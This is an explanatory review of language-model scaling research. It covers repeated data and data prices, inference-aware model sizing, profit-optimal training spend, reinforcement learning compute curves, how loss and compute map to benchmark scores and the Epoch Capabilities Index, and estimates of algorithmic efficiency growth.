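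The two most recent studies disagree on how the value of repeated tokens changes as the number of training tokens per parameter rises. Qin and colleagues find that it falls, whereas Chai and Xiong find that it rises. In Chai and Xiong's runs, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, but only after about ten epochs at 300. Chai and Xiong's evidence is more direct because they read these values from measured losses. Qin and colleagues inferred theirs from a fitted law, a method that Chai and Xiong show turns small errors in the loss into large errors in the value of a token. But Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay while Chai and Xiong used none, and neither study trained a model close to the size of a frontier model.

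Qin and colleagues also had a model with 1.7 billion parameters paraphrase the training documents. Small models with little training text did better with paraphrases than with plain repetition, but the researchers' fit implies that paraphrasing stops helping when the model being trained has 7 billion parameters or more. A more capable paraphrasing model might do better.

### When new data has a price

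Developers can often buy more data, so they choose between paying for new tokens and paying for compute to reuse old ones. Bryant and Liu calculated the best choice for a total budget worth about 10²² FLOP. They expressed the price of each unique token as the number of FLOP the same money would buy.

| Price of a unique token | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | Share of budget spent on data | Loss |
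|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 0% | 2.14 |
| 10¹⁰ FLOP (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 12% | 2.14 |
| 10¹² FLOP (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 63% | 2.30 |
| 10¹³ FLOP (expert or simulated data) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 86% | 2.66 |

If an H800 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at a quarter of its peak speed, 10¹² FLOP per token comes to about $2 per million tokens. As data becomes more expensive, the best model becomes smaller and trains for more epochs on less text. The exact figures are not very reliable, because Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration. Their formula also has no penalty for the number of epochs as such, since it predicts the lowest loss reached at any point in a run.

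### Why heavy use favours a smaller model

Since inference takes about 2N FLOP per token, a smaller model saves compute on every token it processes for users. It can still match the loss of a larger model if it trains on more text. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this saving to the Chinchilla calculation. For a given loss, they minimised training and inference compute together:

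6ND + 2NQ

where Q is the number of tokens the model will process in use. Holding the loss fixed and setting the derivatives to zero gives

αA/N^α = (1 + Q/(3D)) βB/D^β

With Q = 0, this is the Chinchilla condition. A larger Q raises the factor in brackets, which makes the best N smaller and the best D larger. The condition has no simple solution for N, so Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically.

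The table applies the refitted Chinchilla formula to three models with the same predicted loss of 1.974. Compute is in units of 10²³ FLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Total compute with 1 trillion tokens of use | With 10 trillion | With 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 5.9 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 152 |
| 37 billion | 3.4 trillion | 7.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 80 |
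| 21 billion | 13.6 trillion | 17.2 | 17.6 | 21.4 | 59 |

The Chinchilla-sized model needs the least total compute if people use it little. Halving its size raises training compute by about a quarter, but the smaller model takes less compute to run, so its total is lower after roughly 2 trillion tokens of use. At 10 trillion tokens, the half-sized model needs 28% less compute in total. The smallest model needs almost three times as much training compute as the largest, so it saves compute overall only with very heavy use.

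Sardana and colleagues found similar savings using the original Chinchilla constants. A developer that expected 2 trillion tokens of use could match the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model with 17% less total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. A developer that expected 10 trillion tokens of use and wanted the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model would do best to train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data, which would save 28%.

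These savings depend on small models continuing to improve far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models. Loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, which had 150 million parameters, and up to 1,000 for larger ones. But formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much the extra data would help. The 21-billion-parameter model in the table has about 650 tokens per parameter, so it would probably need more training than the table shows.

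Developers already train well past the Chinchilla ratio. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, and Kim and colleagues say developers now train small models on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. Such models can be the best use of a budget that also covers inference, even though they are not compute-optimal for training alone. A shortage of text limits this approach, since the smallest model in the table needs ten times as much text as the largest.

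### How much a profit-seeking firm would train

Sardana and colleagues take the quality of the model and the amount of use as given. In reality, a better model attracts more use and can command a higher price. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a firm that chooses the model's size, its training data and the number of tokens to sell. The firm maximises

profit = pt − (6ND + 2Nt)/H

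where t is the number of tokens sold, p is their price and H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. The price rises with the model's quality and falls as the firm sells more.

A firm limited by compute responds to cheaper hardware by training larger models on more data. If data is the constraint instead, the best model size depends on the amount of data and not on the price of compute, so cheaper chips reduce the firm's training bill rather than leading to a larger run. With α and β about equal, the best training expenditure is proportional to D²/H, so twice the data justifies about four times the spending.

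Hao and Merrill conclude from this model that the current fivefold yearly growth in training compute is too fast. Under their default assumption about demand, training spending can grow by at most a factor of 4.1 a year and still be profit-optimal. But that limit applies to dollars, while the fivefold growth is in FLOP. They assume a dollar buys 1.37 times as many FLOP each year, so fivefold growth in FLOP means only about 3.6-fold growth in spending, which is within the limit. This does not show that current spending is profitable, because the limit is only an upper bound, and a tighter one may exist, according to a note left in the paper.

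Hao and Merrill's warning about stalled hardware is sounder. If chips stopped getting cheaper, fivefold growth in FLOP would require fivefold growth in spending, which exceeds the limit even under their most generous assumption about demand. Their model also assumes a monopoly and leaves out the trade-off that Sardana and colleagues studied. In their formula, quality depends only on whichever of model size and data is the bottleneck, so extra data can never make up for a smaller model.

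### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model generates several attempts at a problem, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with compute in this kind of training. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematical problems. Instead of a power law in the loss, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate, the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed:

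P = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

P₀ is the pass rate at the start, P_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s determines how steeply the curve rises. For the paper's final training method, s was about 2. With that value, a run makes 90% of its possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid, so any further compute can add at most the last 1%.

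Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the extrapolation closely matched the run's results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. They also found that a method that looks better at a small budget can have a lower ceiling, so a short comparison can favour the wrong method.

Several changes raised the ceiling:

- Greater numerical precision in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the method. Repeated runs of the final method differed by only about 0.02.
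- A different loss function and larger batches also raised it.
- Allowing up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate.
- A larger mixture-of-experts model, with 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

These effects do not simply add up. When Khatri and colleagues removed the improvements from the final method one at a time, the smaller model's ceiling hardly changed, and the main loss was in efficiency. Still, a laboratory whose run is near its ceiling would gain much more from a better method or a stronger starting model than from more compute.

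Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed budget within reinforcement learning. They measure compute as the total number of attempts:

attempts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × training steps

Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. On easier problems, 512 attempts per problem remained best even when they tried 2,048. Many attempts are needed to find a rare success on hard problems, and they make the model more consistent on easy ones. Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts hardly mattered, but they compared only 8 to 32 per problem. Cheng and colleagues also found that the best number depends on the base model and the set of problems, so the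 exact values may not carry over to other models.

Other recent work studies how to split the rest of the budget. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds reinforcement learning compute roughly constant and divides it between model size, search, learning and feedback, including the compute used to score attempts. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size follows a power law in training compute, and notes that there are few earlier studies. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) identifies a larger gap, since pretraining laws leave out the reinforcement learning that follows and laws for later training take the pretrained model as given.

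Frontier laboratories publish little about how their reinforcement learning scales. Khatri and colleagues could cite only a few figures, which give the compute used but not the resulting improvement. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 100,000 H800 GPU hours, 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The published scaling curves come from much smaller models, mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

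### The cost of longer reasoning

Longer reasoning also increases the compute needed to run the finished model. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate 32,000 tokens. A billion such answers would take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as Chinchilla's whole training run. Khatri and colleagues' results on longer attempts are evidence that the extra tokens can improve performance, but they do not give a general law for how much run-time reasoning helps at each model size.

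It is therefore hard to determine the best size for a model that reasons at length. Each answer uses many tokens, which raises Q and favours a smaller model. But in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the larger model reached a higher performance ceiling and matched the smaller one with far less reinforcement learning compute. The larger model might also need fewer tokens per problem, which would offset part of its higher compute per token. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a scaling law that covers pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement learning data together.

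## What extra training compute buys in capability

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but people mostly want a model to solve a problem or write a working program. Predicting what a model trained on a given budget can do therefore also requires relating compute or loss to capability. This relationship is looser than the scaling laws for loss, and it holds better for averages over many tasks than for any single ability.

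### How a small fall in loss can matter

Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with scored answers. In one simple case, the link from loss to success is exact. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Since loss is the negative logarithm of those probabilities, an answer of n tokens has the probability

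P = e^(−nℓ)

where ℓ is the model's average loss on the answer's tokens. For an answer of 100 tokens, a loss of 0.05 gives a success rate of 0.7%, a loss of 0.02 gives 14%, and a loss of 0.01 gives 37%. A fall of 0.04, which would hardly show on a chart of total loss, makes success about 55 times as likely.

Irreducible loss also matters less for tasks such as mathematics. It makes up most of the loss on ordinary text, but the answer to a mathematical problem follows from the question, so the loss on that answer can in principle fall close to zero.

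Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found a law of this kind on twelve benchmarks:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Here Q is the share of tasks a model gets right, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. The formula has no error floor, on the assumption that unlimited compute would give a perfect score. The table applies the formula to an imaginary benchmark with an α of 0.3.

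| Compute, relative to the first run | −ln Q | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.31 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.16 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 86% |

Each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, so the gains in the middle column keep shrinking. But the share of tasks solved rises faster and faster until it reaches 37%, after which the rise slows. The same model family can therefore show shrinking gains in loss and growing gains on a benchmark.

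### How well compute predicts benchmark scores

The usual forecast has two steps. Researchers first predict the loss from compute and then convert the loss into a score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the common form of the second step:

score ≈ a σ(b(L − l₀)) + c

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The constants a, b, c and l₀ belong to one benchmark and one family of models, so researchers have to fit them again for any other pair.

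Krajewski and colleagues predict the score directly from compute instead of predicting the loss first, because errors in the two steps compound. They fitted their law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The test was fairly easy, though, because all the models had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the extrapolation was short, and the fit left out runs that scored within five points of random guessing. The result is therefore of little use for predicting when a model will first become able to do a task.

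Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied mathematical problems that a model answers in free text. They used the Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and measured pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. One of their laws uses only compute, and another uses parameters and tokens:

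−ln(pass-at-k) = E + K / C^κ

−ln(pass-at-k) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

All the constants depend on the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the compute law follows from the law in parameters and tokens. For each budget, they chose the N and D that minimise the right-hand side, as in the derivation of the Chinchilla split. The minima trace out the compute law, with κ = αβ/(α+β), the same relation as for loss. The compute law is therefore the lower envelope of the other law: at a given budget, no split gives a lower value of −ln(pass-at-k), and a poor split gives a higher one. A model r times the best size multiplies the reducible term by

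Φ = (β r^(−α) + α r^β) / (α + β)

and needs Φ^(1/κ) times as much compute as a well-split run with the same success rate. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, this gives the same penalties as for loss. Compute alone predicts capability only if developers split it well.

The fits poorly predict the highest score a method can reach. For one attempt per problem on GSM8K, the compute law has an E of about 2, so a Pythia-style model could never solve more than about 14% of the problems. The law in parameters and tokens describes the same models, but its E of 3.87 implies a ceiling of 2%. Forecasts were reliable only when the largest run in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute.

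Many tasks do not follow such laws. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell with scale, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. Some of these irregular results came from how the experiments were set up. For example, a test of common-sense questions gave an erratic trend in one study and a clean one in another, and a reading test seemed to have no trend because the models in one study were too similar in loss.

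Loss remains a useful guide to capability among models trained with the same recipe. Lourie and colleagues cite several studies in which models of different sizes performed about equally well once they reached the same loss. But when Lourie and colleagues changed the text used to measure loss, the ranking of two training data sets could reverse. A lower loss is therefore weak evidence that one model is more capable than another trained on different data.

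### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a small range of ability. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which nearly all new models score close to the maximum. To compare models over longer periods, it combines benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

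The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(a(ECI − d))

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. A model whose ECI equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates every model's ECI and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using models tested on several benchmarks to connect the scales. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The calculation does not use training compute or release dates.

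A benchmark's slope determines how much its score rises for a given gain in ECI. ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a programming benchmark, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising ECI from 145 to 150 increases the expected score from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML.

A model's ECI also depends on inference compute, because the index takes each model's best score across effort settings (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). A model can therefore gain points by reasoning for longer, with no additional training.

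### What one doubling of compute buys

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the slope of that line with a regression across models. They define capability as e^ECI and obtain an elasticity of about 6.5, which means that 1% more compute raises e^ECI by about 6.5%. In ECI points, the gain from a doubling is

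6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5

and the gain from a tenfold increase is about 15. A doubling multiplies e^ECI itself by about 90, but this large number has no practical meaning, because the exponential is only a convenient definition.

In the ECI formula, each additional point multiplies the odds of success, Q/(1 − Q), by a fixed factor. A straight line of ECI against the logarithm of compute therefore means that the odds on each benchmark grow as a power of compute. With Cunningham's slope, doubling compute multiplies the odds by about 2.6 on ARC-AGI and 1.4 on WeirdML. This fits the S-shaped rise that researchers see on individual benchmarks.

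However, a slope estimated across models probably overstates how much extra compute improves capability when methods are fixed. Models trained with more compute are often newer and use better methods, so the slope includes some of the improvement from methods. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained with one recipe. The table converts their slopes to the ECI scale, on which one of their original units equals about 24 points. The last column comes from straight lines fitted to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores for the same models, with compute calculated as 6ND.

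| Family | Ho's slope, original units | ECI points per doubling, from Ho's slope | ECI points per doubling, from 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

All these values are below 4.5. They are rough, because each family has only three or four models and the smallest models' scores are very uncertain. Still, 2 to 4 points per doubling is a better estimate for fixed methods. This matters for Cunningham's condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which uses 6.5 and would be harder to meet with a lower value.

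Most of the evidence that the line stays straight is also old. Cunningham and colleagues note that compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain, and they ask for newer data to check whether the line bends.

### Diminishing returns in loss, steady gains in ability

ECI can rise in a straight line while loss falls slowly because the two scales measure different things. A small improvement in every token can turn a long answer from nearly always wrong into often right. Whether progress looks fast or slow therefore depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a natural unit like the degree Celsius, which always marks the same increase in temperature. A benchmark can show which of two models is better, but not by how much in a sense that carries over to other uses. A straight line on an index like ECI therefore does not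 prove that each doubling of compute is equally useful.

Time is a more natural unit for measuring capability. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched in 2025. At 2 to 4.5 points per doubling of compute, each doubling of compute would multiply the time horizon by about 1.3 to 1.9. Exponential growth in compute would then produce exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can do, even as the loss slowly approached its floor.

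The conversion is approximate. Ho and colleagues' capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, but only among the models METR had tested. Also, a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as valuable.

### Hard cases

Several kinds of evidence cast doubt on the assumption that capability depends only on effective compute. Arguments about accelerating AI progress often make this assumption, which implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling physical compute.

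Some abilities appear abruptly, sometimes because of how they are scored. A benchmark that counts only complete answers shows almost no progress until the loss on each token is very low. But Lourie and colleagues note that other jumps remain when researchers change the measure. OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, though results on individual problems did not always improve with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise reports that averages over many tasks rise smoothly, while single tasks may improve, level off or get worse. A smooth trend in the average may therefore fail to predict when a particular ability, such as designing a good experiment, will appear.

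Saturated benchmarks hide progress, and the ECI only partly solves this. Ho and colleagues think the ECI overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well so far. Scores at the top of the scale are also uncertain. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Epoch AI estimates a score of 162.5, with a 90% range from 159.3 to 165.8. That range is wider than the gain from one doubling of compute, so a slight bend in the line at the frontier would be hard to see.

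Post-training can raise capability without changing pretraining compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same pretrained model, but R1 had much more reinforcement learning for reasoning. R1's ECI is 139.7 and V3's is 133.1. Even at 4.5 points per doubling, gaining that much by scaling up training would take almost three times the compute. By comparison, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, took less than 4% of the compute used in pretraining. R1 also writes much longer answers, so part of its advantage comes from inference compute.

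One can save the premise by counting better post-training as algorithmic efficiency. But if every gain that compute does not explain counts as efficiency, the premise is true by definition. It becomes testable only with the further claim that an improvement is worth the same factor of compute at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how this could fail:

capability = min(A, T) × T

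where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. With T fixed, capability would never exceed T², however good the algorithms became.

### Narrow and broad capability

A single capability index can also hide uneven progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve AI algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic value. AI research could accelerate through narrow capability alone. But if each improvement in algorithms added less to broad capability than the last, the effect on the economy might not accelerate.

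Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some evidence of such a gap. With reasoning models, progress became two to three times faster on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematical ability. These measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. An index based on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

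*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also suggests a common factor. It compares the ECI with an index built from different benchmarks and reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions, so models that do better on one set of tests nearly always do better on the other. The gap between programming and other work could still be growing, because two abilities can improve at very different speeds and remain almost perfectly correlated. Ho and colleagues found specialisation even within the ECI's data, where some Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Both indices also leave out most economically useful work, which is hard to turn into a test.

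### Fixed compute and fixed methods

If a developer had a fixed limit on FLOP per training run and no new methods, capability could not rise past the frontier described by the compute law. More attempts or longer reasoning could still raise success rates by using more inference compute, but in Schaeffer's fits this also has limits. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the fitted success rate levelled off at about 64% even with 10,000 attempts per problem, however much compute went into training.

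With a fixed stock of chips, training ten times as long, say two and a half years instead of three months, would add about 7 to 15 ECI points. The best models gained about 14 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026, when hardware and methods were both improving.

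## How better algorithms substitute for compute

A better training method lets a laboratory reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. Published estimates of how fast methods improve range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, partly because they measure different things. They also cover years when training compute was growing several-fold a year, so they do not directly show how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a simulation study, identifies the rate of efficiency progress as the largest source of uncertainty about whether self-sustaining acceleration could happen.

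### Reading a gain off two scaling curves

Suppose a laboratory has fitted one scaling law to an old training method and another to a new one. The old method reaches a given loss with C_old FLOP and the new method reaches it with C_new. The gain in algorithmic efficiency is

G = C_old / C_new

On a chart of loss against the logarithm of compute, log G is the horizontal distance between the two curves. This distance can vary with compute, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain G as a function of compute.

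If both methods follow a power law with the same floor, their losses are E + a/C^α for the old method and E + b/C^β for the new one. Setting the two equal and solving for the ratio gives

G = (a/b)^(1/α) × C_new^(β/α − 1)

When the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. For example, a method that cuts the reducible loss by 10% at every scale has a gain of 1.8 if the exponent is 0.178, the value from the refitted Chinchilla formula. When the new method has the larger exponent, its curve is steeper and the gain is scale-dependent, growing with compute. A gain of "three times" therefore means little unless the older method and the amount of compute are also given.

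### Cheaper training, cheaper inference and a higher ceiling

Algorithmic efficiency usually refers to reducing the compute needed to train a model to a fixed capability level. If an improvement shifts the whole curve of capability against compute, it also raises the level a laboratory can reach on a fixed budget, because a G-fold efficiency gain has the same effect as G times the compute. At 2 to 4 ECI points per doubling of compute, a threefold gain would add about 3 to 6 points with no new chips.

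Some methods reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without raising the highest level anyone can reach. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but it does not provide a way to train a better model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

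Reducing the compute needed for inference is separate from reducing training compute, and it lets a fixed number of chips run more copies of a model. The two goals can conflict. For example, a developer may use more compute to train a smaller model for longer because the smaller model takes less compute to run.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly inference becomes cheaper from the cost of running models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, at the lowest token prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. Part of that fall came from competition, so they repeated the calculation for open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can download and run them. For these models, the cost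 fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that algorithms improved by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 6.8.

That number uses price as a stand-in for compute and depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included open-weight models that offered poor value, the adjusted estimate was 0.85, which means no clear improvement. Although inference at a fixed level of performance became cheaper, the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

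### How fast training efficiency has grown

Most later work on training efficiency starts from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results from hundreds of language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts performance from a model's parameters, training data and publication date. Their estimate of algorithmic progress is the effect of the date, converted into compute. According to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), the performance figures came from WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard test texts. The estimate therefore covers only pretraining.

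Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from METR's time horizon instead. In their model, a doubling of efficiency lengthens the time horizon as much as a doubling of training compute. Measuring all growth in doublings a year, this gives

growth in efficiency = (growth in time horizon) / γ − growth in training compute

where γ is the number of doublings of time horizon that one doubling of compute brings when methods stay the same. They tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope fitted the 30 data points fairly well, though the curves levelled off somewhat at the top.

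MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes another approach. It draws a line through the models that each set a new low for the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and measures how steeply the line falls. In 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the available estimates of algorithmic progress and gave a best guess for all of training, including post-training.

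| Source | What became cheaper | Period | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining to a fixed accuracy of prediction | 2012–2023 | 3 (95% range 1.5 to 64) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training to a fixed time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | All training to a fixed capability | Guess made in 2026 | 10 (80% range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Training to a level that other models may already have reached | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

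Differences in scope explain part of the spread. The threefold figure leaves out reinforcement learning and other post-training, which brought large gains after 2023. MIRI's figure includes post-training but measures catch-up, in which a developer can copy published methods or distil a stronger model. It is therefore weaker evidence of how fast the leading laboratory can improve on the best existing models.

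The data are also poor. Epoch AI points out that developers often don't disclose training compute and that benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long trends. Extrapolating from only a few models can then give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extending that pace over a year would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

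Larger statistical models have problems too. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. If laboratories with more compute tend to have better or worse methods, the calculation can attribute an effect of methods to compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI reports an argument by Whitfill that, because of this, progress could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

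Even a good estimate of total progress leaves a wide range for the contribution of algorithms, because the contribution of compute has to be subtracted. The best models gained about 14 ECI points a year between September 2024 and June 2026. At 2 to 4 points per doubling, that equals 3.5 to 7 doublings of effective compute a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it accounted for 2.3 of those doublings. That leaves 1.2 to 4.7 doublings for algorithms, or a factor of 2.3 to 26 a year. Every estimate in the table except the upper part of MIRI's range falls within those limits, so the evidence supports "several times a year" much better than any particular number.

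### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume the same rate of improvement at every amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by trying to reproduce the historical gain from the individual inventions behind it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, so the inventions of those years should together account for roughly that much.

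Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. It needed 1.44 times as much with the older way of encoding each token's position, 1.67 times as much with the older optimiser, and 1.87 times as much with the normalisation layers in their older position. The older learning rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

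The changes also helped less in combination than their separate gains implied. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives a factor of 3.55, but the model with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as the model with none. The full step from a pre-2017 design to a modern Transformer gave a factor of 7.9. Including estimates from other work for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

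Gundlach and colleagues then compared how LSTMs and Transformers improve with compute. The LSTM, which processes text one token at a time, was the standard design before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The researchers trained both at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the best runs of each. With a floor of 1.9, the exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later changes had little effect on the exponent.

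With those exponents, the formula for G gives a Transformer advantage that grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The measured advantage was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated an advantage of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

They divided the gain at 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, as follows:

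| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The Chinchilla correction counts as scale-dependent because Kaplan's rule wastes a growing share of compute as budgets rise. The correction's contribution to the reconstructed progress is uncertain, since nobody knows how closely most developers followed Kaplan's rule or Chinchilla's. Together, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that progress.

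With compute fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions give a total gain of only about 20-fold. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the difference as 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The current version of Gundlach's paper implies somewhat lower rates of 1.3-fold a year at small scale (20-fold over eleven years) and 2.1-fold at the frontier (3,360-fold over the same period).

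The Transformer's advantage almost certainly grew over the range of compute that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but its size at the frontier is much less certain. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation over about five powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than into scaling Transformers, and better-tuned LSTMs might have a steeper curve.

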